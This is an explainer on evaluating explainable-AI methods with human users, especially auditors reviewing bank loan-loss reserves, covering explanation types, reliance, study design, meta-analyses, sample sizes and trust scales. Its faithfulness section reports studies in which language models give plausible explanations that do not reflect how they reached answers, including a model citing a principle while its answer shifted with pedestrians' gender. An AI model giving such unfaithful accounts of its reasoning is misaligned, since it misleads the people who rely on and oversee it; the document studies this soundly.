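# Evaluating AI explanations with people: trust, action and auditors' use of models

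## Explanations, auditors and the outcomes that can be measured

An AI explanation accompanies a model's output and gives information about why the model produced it. It is meant to help a person accept, question or reject the output on good grounds. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops such explanations. Some researchers in the field evaluate explanations with people by giving them to users and recording what the users believe, decide and do. Financial auditors are demanding users because they check whether a company's accounts are fairly stated and are accountable for the result, yet many of the figures they check are estimates with no right answer to look up.

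### An auditor, a bank and a model

A bank's loan-loss reserve, or allowance, is the money it sets aside for loans it does not expect borrowers to repay. If the reserve is too low, the bank's reported profit is too high. Auditors find the figure hard to check. XBRL US (2026) quotes a 2023 filing by JPMorgan Chase that lists the allowance as a critical audit matter because of the "significant judgment and estimation by management" it requires.

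*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms reviewed such a reserve. The final version appeared in the Journal of Accounting Research as *Man Versus Machine* (2022). In the scenario, the participants' audit firm had graded the bank's loans independently, and its grades implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some participants were told that the grades came from the firm's AI system, others that they came from its human specialists. The bank and the firm disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. Prices had risen since the last appraisals, and the bank had raised its values more than the firm had. The bank's managers preferred to change nothing. Each participant then had to propose an adjustment.

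### What the auditor might see

Participants in that experiment read a summary of the firm's method, but explainable AI offers other kinds of information. In an invented example, a bank has graded a $10 million loan "pass" and a model has graded it "substandard". The collateral is a building appraised at $11.5 million. The table shows what five types of explanation might look like on the auditor's screen.

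| Type | What it contains | What the auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each input's contribution to the output | Loan size relative to collateral +0.45; age of appraisal +0.20; payment record −0.10 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the output | If the building had gained 9% since the appraisal instead of 6%, the grade would be "pass" |
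| Similar past cases | The nearest earlier examples, with their outcomes | Two office loans of similar size and collateral, both of which ended in default |
| Rule trace | The rules that the program applied, in order | Appraisal over 12 months old: raise value by 6%. Loan above 80% of the new value: grade "substandard" |
| Written justification | Prose from a language model | "The loan is large relative to a cautious estimate of the building's value, which leaves little protection if rents fall." |

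Audit guidance already covers feature attributions. *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an imaginary firm that builds a tool to flag unusual journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger. The firm can add SHAP or LIME, two common attribution techniques. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. Both describe how inputs relate to outputs but not how the model processes those inputs internally, which the FRC accepts. In *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026), the attribution for one company with suspicious accounts listed five items, including short-term provisions and fixed assets. The researchers then matched those items to critical remarks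 in past audit reports, which they could reword as suggestions for the auditor.

One advantage of a counterfactual explanation is that anyone with access to the model can check it by making the change, rerunning the model and seeing whether the output flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this check to counterfactuals that language models write about their own answers. It also measures how small the change is and how much it overlaps with the evidence human annotators marked as relevant.

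When an explanation shows similar past cases, the auditor has to draw the comparison, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified either tabular records or short texts with a model's advice. Examples were the only type of explanation that improved overall performance in either task; highlighting the important inputs did not. It is unclear whether the result carries over to professionals, who can remember cases of their own.

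### Faithfulness and plausibility

The written justification is the easiest of the five to read, but its connection to the model's calculation is the hardest to establish. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A sentence about cautious property values could persuade an audit partner even if the model had graded the loan by its postcode. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

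They also show why good decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. An experiment with auditors can therefore establish that an explanation is useful, but testing whether it is faithful requires a separate experiment.

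One such test asks an observer to predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave an observer a model's answer to one question and asked how the same model would answer a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. They expressed the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

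If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they did carry information. But between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car drive straight cited a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The observers were also language models, so how much a human auditor would learn from the same explanations is still unknown.

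These results are more favourable than earlier ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations plausible by default. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on naturally worded questions, though less often in models built to reason at length. Researchers also have no agreed measure of faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

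Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI does not think an explanation has to be faithful in this sense. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, he defended explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not the model reached it that way. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, records the talk. Clark's view has some merit for the bank's auditor, who can check the appraisal and the price index against documents and base the adjustment on those. It has much less merit for someone who must decide whether the model may grade the next ten thousand loans, because that decision depends on what the model actually does.

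### Who receives the explanation, and what they decide

The auditor in the opening case uses a model as evidence for a decision about the accounts: whether to propose an adjustment, how large, and what further work to do first. The FRC leaves full responsibility for audit quality with the firm and the partner in charge, so a wrong output does not excuse a wrong decision. An auditor can also misread a sound output and rely on it in the wrong way, a risk the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) points to in its summary of the FRC's 2026 guidance.

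Other auditors and specialists examine the model itself. In a bank, a model validator checks whether a model performs as expected, what its limits are and whether it needs correction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess a model's design when reviewing its theory is less practical. Under the same guidance, internal auditors instead assess whether the bank's whole process for managing such models is rigorous. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover justifications written by language models.

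For this kind of examination, Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. They ask whether the examiner understands the system, whether the explanations are faithful and stable, and whether they cover enough cases. They also include the examiner's self-reported trust, which is harder to defend as a measure of success because an explanation that exposes a serious defect should lower trust.

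A regulator usually receives explanations of a model second-hand, from the firm that runs it, and decides whether the firm controls the model adequately or whether action is needed. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, addresses how regulators should handle this. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper finds that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain their models. CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, reports that the paper proposes requiring a higher level of explanation for more important uses.

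In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says that banks use AI mainly for preparatory work, such as refreshing credit scores and collateral values, and typically not to set the loan-loss reserve. Using it to set the reserve is difficult because regulators and auditors need to know which factors the model considered, how it turned them into a reserve figure, and why the result differs from one loan to the next.

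### Five outcomes

An explanation can change what people say, what they do, or both, and researchers need separate words for the possible effects.

Stated trust is the trust in a model that a person reports, usually on a questionnaire. An auditor who marks 6 out of 7 beside "I trust this model's loan grades" has stated high trust. Reliance is acting on the model's advice, whether or not the advice is right. The same auditor relies fully on the model by proposing the entire $28 million. The loan-loss experiment suggests how far the two can diverge. Participants gave the AI system and the human specialists similar credibility ratings, 5.61 and 5.92 out of 7. Yet when the bank had used a highly structured method for its own estimate, the average proposed adjustment was $11.2 million with the AI system and $19.8 million with the specialists. The ratings are an imperfect stand-in for trust, because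 participants were asked whether the audit firm regarded the source as credible. The finding that structure mattered more with the AI system is also statistically significant only when 29 people who failed checks on the case details are excluded.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a model grades 80 of 100 loans correctly. Without explanations, an auditor follows 60 of the 80 correct grades and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the auditor follows 70 of the correct grades and all 20 of the wrong ones. Reliance rises from 70 loans to 90, but the auditor still makes only 70 right decisions. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), earlier studies found much the same pattern, with people accepting advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the model was correct. Measuring appropriate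 reliance requires a known right answer, which a loan-loss reserve does not have. It is therefore difficult to call the smaller adjustments in the experiment a mistake, even though the case materials hinted at bias in the bank's figures.

Adoption is a decision to start or keep using a model. In the FRC's example, the audit firm requires auditors to use its journal-entry tool on every engagement where the data are good enough and other procedures have not already reduced the risk of fraud to an acceptably low level. The firm has then adopted the tool regardless of what an individual auditor thinks of it, and the auditor may still disagree with every entry it flags.

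Actionability is how far an explanation leads its user to a specific, feasible and correct next step. In the same FRC example, the tool flags certain entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team checks the values and finds that they are correct and that the flags do not point to fraud. Because the explanation named the description as part of the reason, the team then checks the other entries with that description and finds that someone had recorded it wrongly.

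People may also want a model's advice without wanting the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, advised by a model that predicted default. When explanations showed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often. When their own bonus depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. Whether the overrides were appropriate depends on whether the standard is profit or fair treatment, so researchers have to choose that standard before scoring participants' reliance on the model.

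### From expert systems to explainable AI

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces the wish for machines that can explain their conclusions to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical system Mycin, which reasoned with explicit rules. These systems had explanation facilities that described the program's goals and strategies in words, and accounting researchers later tested such facilities with auditors. A rule trace had the advantage of coming from the computation itself. Neural networks have no comparable list of rules, so explaining one usually requires a second technique that approximates it.

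That problem gave rise to the field of explainable AI (XAI), with a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow reminded the Dagstuhl seminar of the 2016 vision that an explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, increase the user's understanding, and help someone without knowledge of AI to reach appropriate trust. All three aims concern people, yet Stumpf complained in 2025 that "many XAI studies are never evaluated with humans". The participants found that a leading list of evaluation criteria concentrated on technical properties and omitted or poorly defined trust, reliance, mental workload and the performance of person and model together. Adding criteria would not be enough to solve this, because Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth had already counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications,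 many of them overlapping or under different names.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. Only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the total, had run such tests. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that only one in five had involved users.

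The quality of the 128 studies is also a concern. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many recruited students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts who would use the system. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

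## Choosing the decision, the comparison and the sample

Small samples, stand-in users and single yes-or-no questions are choices researchers make before a study begins. An evaluator has to settle which decision the explanation should improve, what counts as a right decision, who will make it, and what participants without the explanation will see. The evaluator needs these answers to work out how realistic the task must be and how many people to recruit.

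### The decision and its right answer

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) begins its workflow for evaluating explanations with a concrete use case, which researchers define together with people who know the work. For example, an evaluator could ask whether an explanation helps an audit senior decide if a particular loan belongs in the substandard grade. Asking only whether the explanation helps auditors would be too vague to test, because it doesn't specify who is deciding, what they are deciding or when the evaluator can record the decision.

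The evaluator must also know which choice was right. That rules out studying how people set the loan-loss reserve, but not how they grade individual loans. The evaluator can use old loans whose outcomes are now known, or take real loan files and plant errors in some of them. Old loans are more realistic, but a default does not prove that a favourable grade was wrong at the time, since some sound loans fail. With planted errors, the evaluator knows the right answer for certain, but the errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

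Counting right answers may not be enough, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied analysts who review online purchases for card fraud. They measured performance by percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Under their assumptions, a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the shop, because the customer will probably come back. Blocking that purchase loses $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent one of the same size loses $300, almost as much as blocking four legitimate ones. Likewise, for auditors, missing a material misstatement is usually worse than spending an hour on a sound loan. The evaluator should decide how much each kind of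 mistake counts before seeing any results.

### The user and the level of realism

The standard scheme for choosing users and tasks dates from 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts perform the real task, or a shortened version of it. Audit seniors grade loans from real files.
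- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, perform a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Members of the public see a loan and an explanation and predict the model's grade.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. A formal property, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions, stands in for its quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. It could also suit immature methods, or cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. Human-grounded studies suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. For a specific application, testing on the real task gives the strongest evidence, and they also recommended using an explanation written by a human expert as a baseline there. They left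 open which simplified tasks predict performance on real ones.

Chen and Talwalkar add a low-effort screening stage before any study with people. They train a second model to make the user's decision from exactly what the user would see, with and without the explanation. If the explanation does not help even that model, it probably contains little information relevant to the decision. The method's results matched the negative results from the fraud analysts. But the method does not imitate human judgement, so an explanation that passes still needs a test with its intended users.

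### What each comparison group shows

A full design has four groups. In the loan example, they would look like this:

| Group | What the auditor sees | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The loan file | How well auditors do alone |
| AI-only | The file and the model's grade | Against no AI: the value of the model's advice |
| AI with explanation | The file, the grade and the explanation | Against AI-only: what the explanation adds |
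| Placebo | The file, the grade and an uninformative explanation | Against the real explanation: whether its content matters |

Studies that omit the AI-only group can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The anaesthetists did better with the model's risk score and an explanation than with their own knowledge alone. None of them saw the score without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation helped, if at all.

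Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested AI predictions with and without explanations. They recruited 300 crowd workers, who judged either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended. Each worker decided 50 cases with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a rule explaining it. On the income data, workers with either kind of AI support were more accurate than those working alone, but adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone (p = 0.28). Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanation with the whole improvement. On the reoffending data, where the model was right only about 69% of the time, neither kind of support made a significant difference.

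The placebo group is there because people may slow down or feel surer simply from having more to read. Amarasinghe and colleagues made two placebos for their fraud analysts, one listing randomly chosen features of the purchase and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in its timestamp. For written justifications, an evaluator could use the text from a different case as the placebo.

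Placebo explanations are still uncommon in this field, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). A checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, had already recommended random explanations as a baseline for comparative studies. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people learned to solve chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. Those who received useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles than those who received placebos, but satisfaction with the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly.

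*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for prose written by language models. It tested written explanations of energy forecasts on five tasks, with two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. The explanations raised these models' stated confidence without improving their accuracy, and a placebo control indicated that the presence of text, not its content, caused the rise. This is a good reason to include a placebo group in a study with auditors, but it does not show how auditors would respond.

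### How much explanations add

The best estimate of what the AI-only group reveals comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks, in which each decision was either right or wrong. Haag expressed every result as a standardized mean difference:

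(mean score with explanations − mean score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Dividing differences in scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. AI advice with an explanation had an effect of 0.52 compared with no support, but only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation.

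In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so a difference of 0.52 standard deviations is almost 6 points and a difference of 0.09 is 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the explained AI would score higher than a randomly chosen person without support about 64% of the time. They would score higher than a randomly chosen person with AI-only advice 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

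Even the small figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common concerns were that studies poorly described how they assigned people to groups or removed participants after assignment. Compared with AI-only advice, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag's criteria for low risk were also fairly lenient, since a study could meet them without having published an analysis plan in advance.

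An average close to zero can combine explanations that help with others that harm. Results compared with AI-only advice varied more than chance would produce, but most of the excess variation came from five unusual estimates. Without them, the average was 0.10. The type of explanation did not account for the variation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.49). This is weak evidence that the types are equally good, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Given these results, an evaluator cannot pick a type from the literature and assume that it will work.

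A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered nine articles. Haag reports that it also found a small, non-significant advantage for explanations over AI-only advice. Neither result shows how effective written justifications are, since Haag pooled only attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

### What a simplified task can hide

Many studies measure how well people predict the model's output, because this needs no experts and no right answer beyond the output itself. This task is a proxy for the decision that the explanation should improve. Haag excluded these studies, and an experiment from 2020 shows why they can mislead.

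In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked about the fat content. A simulated AI, which was correct for 75% of the meals, came with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised as its explanation. In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

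On the proxy task, people correctly predicted the AI's output 64% of the time with either explanation, and trusted it slightly more when shown similar meals. On the real task, they trusted it more when shown ingredient lists, rating it 3.68 on a five-point scale against 3.44 with similar meals. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Choosing an explanation by trust ratings from the real task would therefore have favoured the ingredient lists, with which people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, and accuracy on the proxy task would not have revealed the difference.

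The researchers suspect that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can skip it. A follow-up with 11 people who thought aloud supports this a little. Most of them preferred the similar meals, as the proxy group had, even though they were doing the real task. Interviewing auditors while they work may therefore change how closely they read the explanations.

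The experiment's results are partly favourable to explanations. Overall accuracy on the real task was 46% without AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with explained advice. People would have scored about 74% by accepting every answer the AI gave.

### The same fraud analysts, twice

A test can be unrealistic even with professional users and real data. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in two experiments with the same three fraud analysts. Both predate explanations written by language models, but they are a rare case of researchers repeating a study of experts under more realistic conditions.

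In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed purchases about which the deployed model was uncertain, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the purchase data alone and 51% when they also saw the model's score. Adding explanations from three attribution methods raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this increase as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

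In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition, added the two placebos and scored decisions by dollar regret, where lower is better.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Dollar regret | Average time (seconds) |
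|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and two of the three significantly slowed the analysts. The placebos performed about as well as the real explanations. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

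The LIME row also shows why the measure matters, since it has the highest accuracy in the table and the worst dollar regret. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition of the experiment. That analyst's dollar regret would be about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were equally large on average.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which change reversed the earlier pattern. The fraud rate is a plausible cause. Analysts who expect most purchases to be honest will approve too many when half are fraudulent, and the first experiment may have measured that mismatch more than the value of the score or the explanations. The second experiment also cannot rule out a modest benefit. With 500 purchases per condition and the researchers' lenient 10% significance threshold,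 the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if the difference was at least about 6 percentage points.

### Where explanations helped experts

The strongest positive results come from two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and exclusion rules. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 Siemens factory workers to check 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and 113 radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw a score from the AI, and roughly half of each sample also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area.

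The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound items people passed and the share of faulty items they caught. Among the workers, it rose from 88.6% with the score alone to 96.3% with the heatmap. Among the radiologists, it rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. Calculated from the published statistics, the standardized effects are roughly 1.0 and 0.5, many times Haag's average. Neither group took longer with the heatmap.

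Heatmaps improved the performance of both groups, but in different ways. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, 96.9% against 86.4% without them. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones, 50.8% against 57.7%. Their performance still improved because the AI was right often enough that the benefit of following more correct predictions outweighed the harm of accepting more wrong ones. With a less accurate model, the same heatmaps might have made their performance worse.

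These results may be so much better than the fraud analysts' because a heatmap points to a place where the user can check the answer. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with an image of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing, but a fraud analyst who learns that the billing address raised the score still cannot see whether the buyer stole the card. Expertise does not seem to explain the difference, because when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, the heatmap still improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points among employees. Another possible reason is that the fraud analysts reviewed only purchases about which the model was unsure, whereas the factory AI alone reached 95.6%.

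Chen and Talwalkar describe a project on matching submitted papers to reviewers that fits this reading. Standard explanations made participants more confident and their choices worse. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile led to better choices than showing the model's score alone, although the highlights described the documents and not the model. For the loan example, this suggests pointing the auditor to the outdated appraisal instead of listing the weight of each input. This is an extrapolation from other trades, and the experiments with auditors come later.

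Senoner and colleagues had no placebo group. Giving some workers a heatmap over a random part of the board would have shown whether the location mattered or whether any marking made workers look harder. The study also excluded 8 of the 56 workers (14%), mostly for running out of time. Haag treats exclusions above 10% as a reason for concern, but Senoner and colleagues report that including these workers did not change the conclusion.

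### How many people the study needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the evaluator wants to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a study would find a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. Applied to Haag's estimates, the formula gives:

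| Comparison | Standardized effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | about 60 |
| Against AI-only, high-risk studies | 0.28 | about 200 |
| Against AI-only, all studies | 0.09 | about 1,940 |
| Against AI-only, low-risk studies | 0.05 | about 6,280 |

Two groups of 1,940 make 3,880 people, half as many as took part in all the AI-only comparisons that Haag pooled. Few evaluators could recruit that many auditors. Suppose an evaluator recruits 98 and divides them into two groups of 49. The smallest effect this study can detect with 80% power is about 0.57, which is larger than the average benefit of explained AI over no help at all. If the true effect is 0.09, the study has about a 7% chance of a significant result. Any significant result would greatly overestimate the effect, because the observed effect must reach about 0.40 to be significant.

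An evaluator would do better to ask what improvement would justify the cost of building the explanation and the time auditors spend reading it, rather than aim for 0.09. If the answer is 5 percentage points, a smaller study will do, and a result near zero with a narrow confidence interval would be a good reason to drop the explanation. A one-point improvement might still matter to a firm that grades ten thousand loans, since it would mean a hundred more correct grades.

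### When auditors are scarce

One remedy is to give each auditor more cases. A person's score on a few cases is partly luck, and the luck averages out as the cases accumulate:

variance of scores = variance in true ability + p(1 − p) ÷ number of cases

Here p is average accuracy. Suppose p is 70%, auditors' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the explanation improves accuracy by 5 points. With 10 cases each, the study needs about 172 auditors per group. With 50 cases it needs 67, and with 200 cases 47. Adding more cases helps little after that, because auditors differ in ability, and even with unlimited cases the study would need about 40 per group.

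Repeated measures remove most of those differences. Each auditor works through some cases with the explanation and others without it, so a strong auditor raises both averages. Under the same assumptions, with 50 cases in each condition, about 27 auditors would be enough instead of 134. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally. Detecting an improvement of 1 point would still require about 660 auditors.

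The weakness of repeated measures is that people carry over what they learn. An auditor who has seen twenty explanations may have noticed that the model overvalues recent appraisals, and will remember this when working without explanations. Haag excluded such designs from the meta-analysis for this reason. The evaluator can reduce the problem by having half of the auditors begin with explanations and half without. The Feedzai experiments did not vary the order. In the second, all three analysts saw the purchase data alone first, then the score, then each explanation in turn, with the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then, which makes the times in the final rows of their results hard to compare with the others.

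Many decisions from one person are also not independent. Buçinca and colleagues' comparison between advice with and without explanations involved 84 people, but the reported test appears to treat their 2,016 answers as if each had come from a different person. That tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. Senoner and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating one score per participant. A mixed model is the more flexible solution, because it uses every decision while allowing for differences between people and between cases:

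log-odds of a right decision = baseline + effect of explanation + auditor's ability + ease of the case

The model treats the last two terms as random draws from a wider population of auditors and cases. If the explanation may help some auditors more than others, the evaluator should also let its effect vary between auditors. Lukassen and colleagues used a model of this kind with a term for each case.

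Statistical models cannot make up for having very few participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, all that were available at the company, so they randomly assigned purchases, rather than analysts, to conditions and checked their results with models that controlled for the analyst. This was a reasonable way to learn whether the explanations helped those three, but it gives little indication of how other analysts would respond. In interviews, one analyst described carefully double-checking the explanations, while another said that an explanation that made no sense was a reason to stop using them.

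## Measuring stated trust with questionnaires

The fraud analysts gave their contrasting views in interviews. A questionnaire turns views like these into scores that an evaluator can compare between groups. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. They adopt the field's most common definition, by Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is an action, so researchers need other methods to measure it.

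Under this definition, people can only trust a model if they have something to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that studies did not fully include vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude in their procedures, so some may have measured something other than trust. For example, an audit senior who must defend a loan grade to a partner is vulnerable to the model's errors, but a crowd worker on a flat fee is not, so the crowd worker's rating may express only a guess about the model's accuracy.

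### The main scales

The most widely used scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, covers automated systems in general. It has seven items expressing trust and five expressing distrust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale on several AI applications and extracted a three-item short form.

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) offers scales specifically for explainable AI. Its trust scale borrows items from older scales, including Jian's. It also includes an explanation satisfaction scale, which users complete after working with the system. An earlier version, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), distinguishes the satisfaction scale from a similar checklist that researchers use to judge an explanation independently.

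| Scale | Items and range | Sample item, paraphrased | Scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12, rated 1–7 | The AI can be depended on | Originally one average with the distrust items reversed; Scharowski and colleagues advise two separate averages | Several factor analyses, most favouring two factors |
| Short form of Jian's scale | 3, rated 1–7 | I feel confident in the AI | One average | Two experiments with 362 people, about half of whom used the short form |
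| Hoffman trust scale | 8, rated 1–5 | I can predict what the AI will produce | One average, with one item reversed | One factor in a test with 1,485 people |
| Hoffman explanation satisfaction scale | 8, rated 1–5 | The explanation was detailed enough | One average | The developers' own checks of its content and of its ability to separate good explanations from poor ones |

Other recent scales have similar names but measure different things. The *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* tested ten items about attitudes to AI in general with 1,406 people in the UK. An auditor could score high on these items and still distrust a particular loan model. The PT-LLM-8, from *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, measures how trustworthy people consider large language models. It could suit a study of written justifications,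 but a person may judge a system trustworthy and still be unwilling to depend on it.

For a study with auditors, Hoffman's trust scale is the simplest choice when one overall score is enough. Jian's scale is better when the evaluator expects active distrust, which Hoffman's scale cannot separate from a lack of trust. The short form suits studies that measure trust repeatedly, because answering 12 questions after every few loans would disrupt the work.

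### Reliability, factor structure and validity

A scale is reliable if its scores contain little random error. Researchers usually check whether people answer its items consistently, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha values above 0.8 count as good. The short form reached 0.97 with three items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92. People treated confidence in the AI, its reliability and their ability to trust it as almost the same question. This makes the score stable, but the second and third items add little information. The full scale reached 0.94 with an average correlation of only about 0.57, because alpha rises with the number of items.

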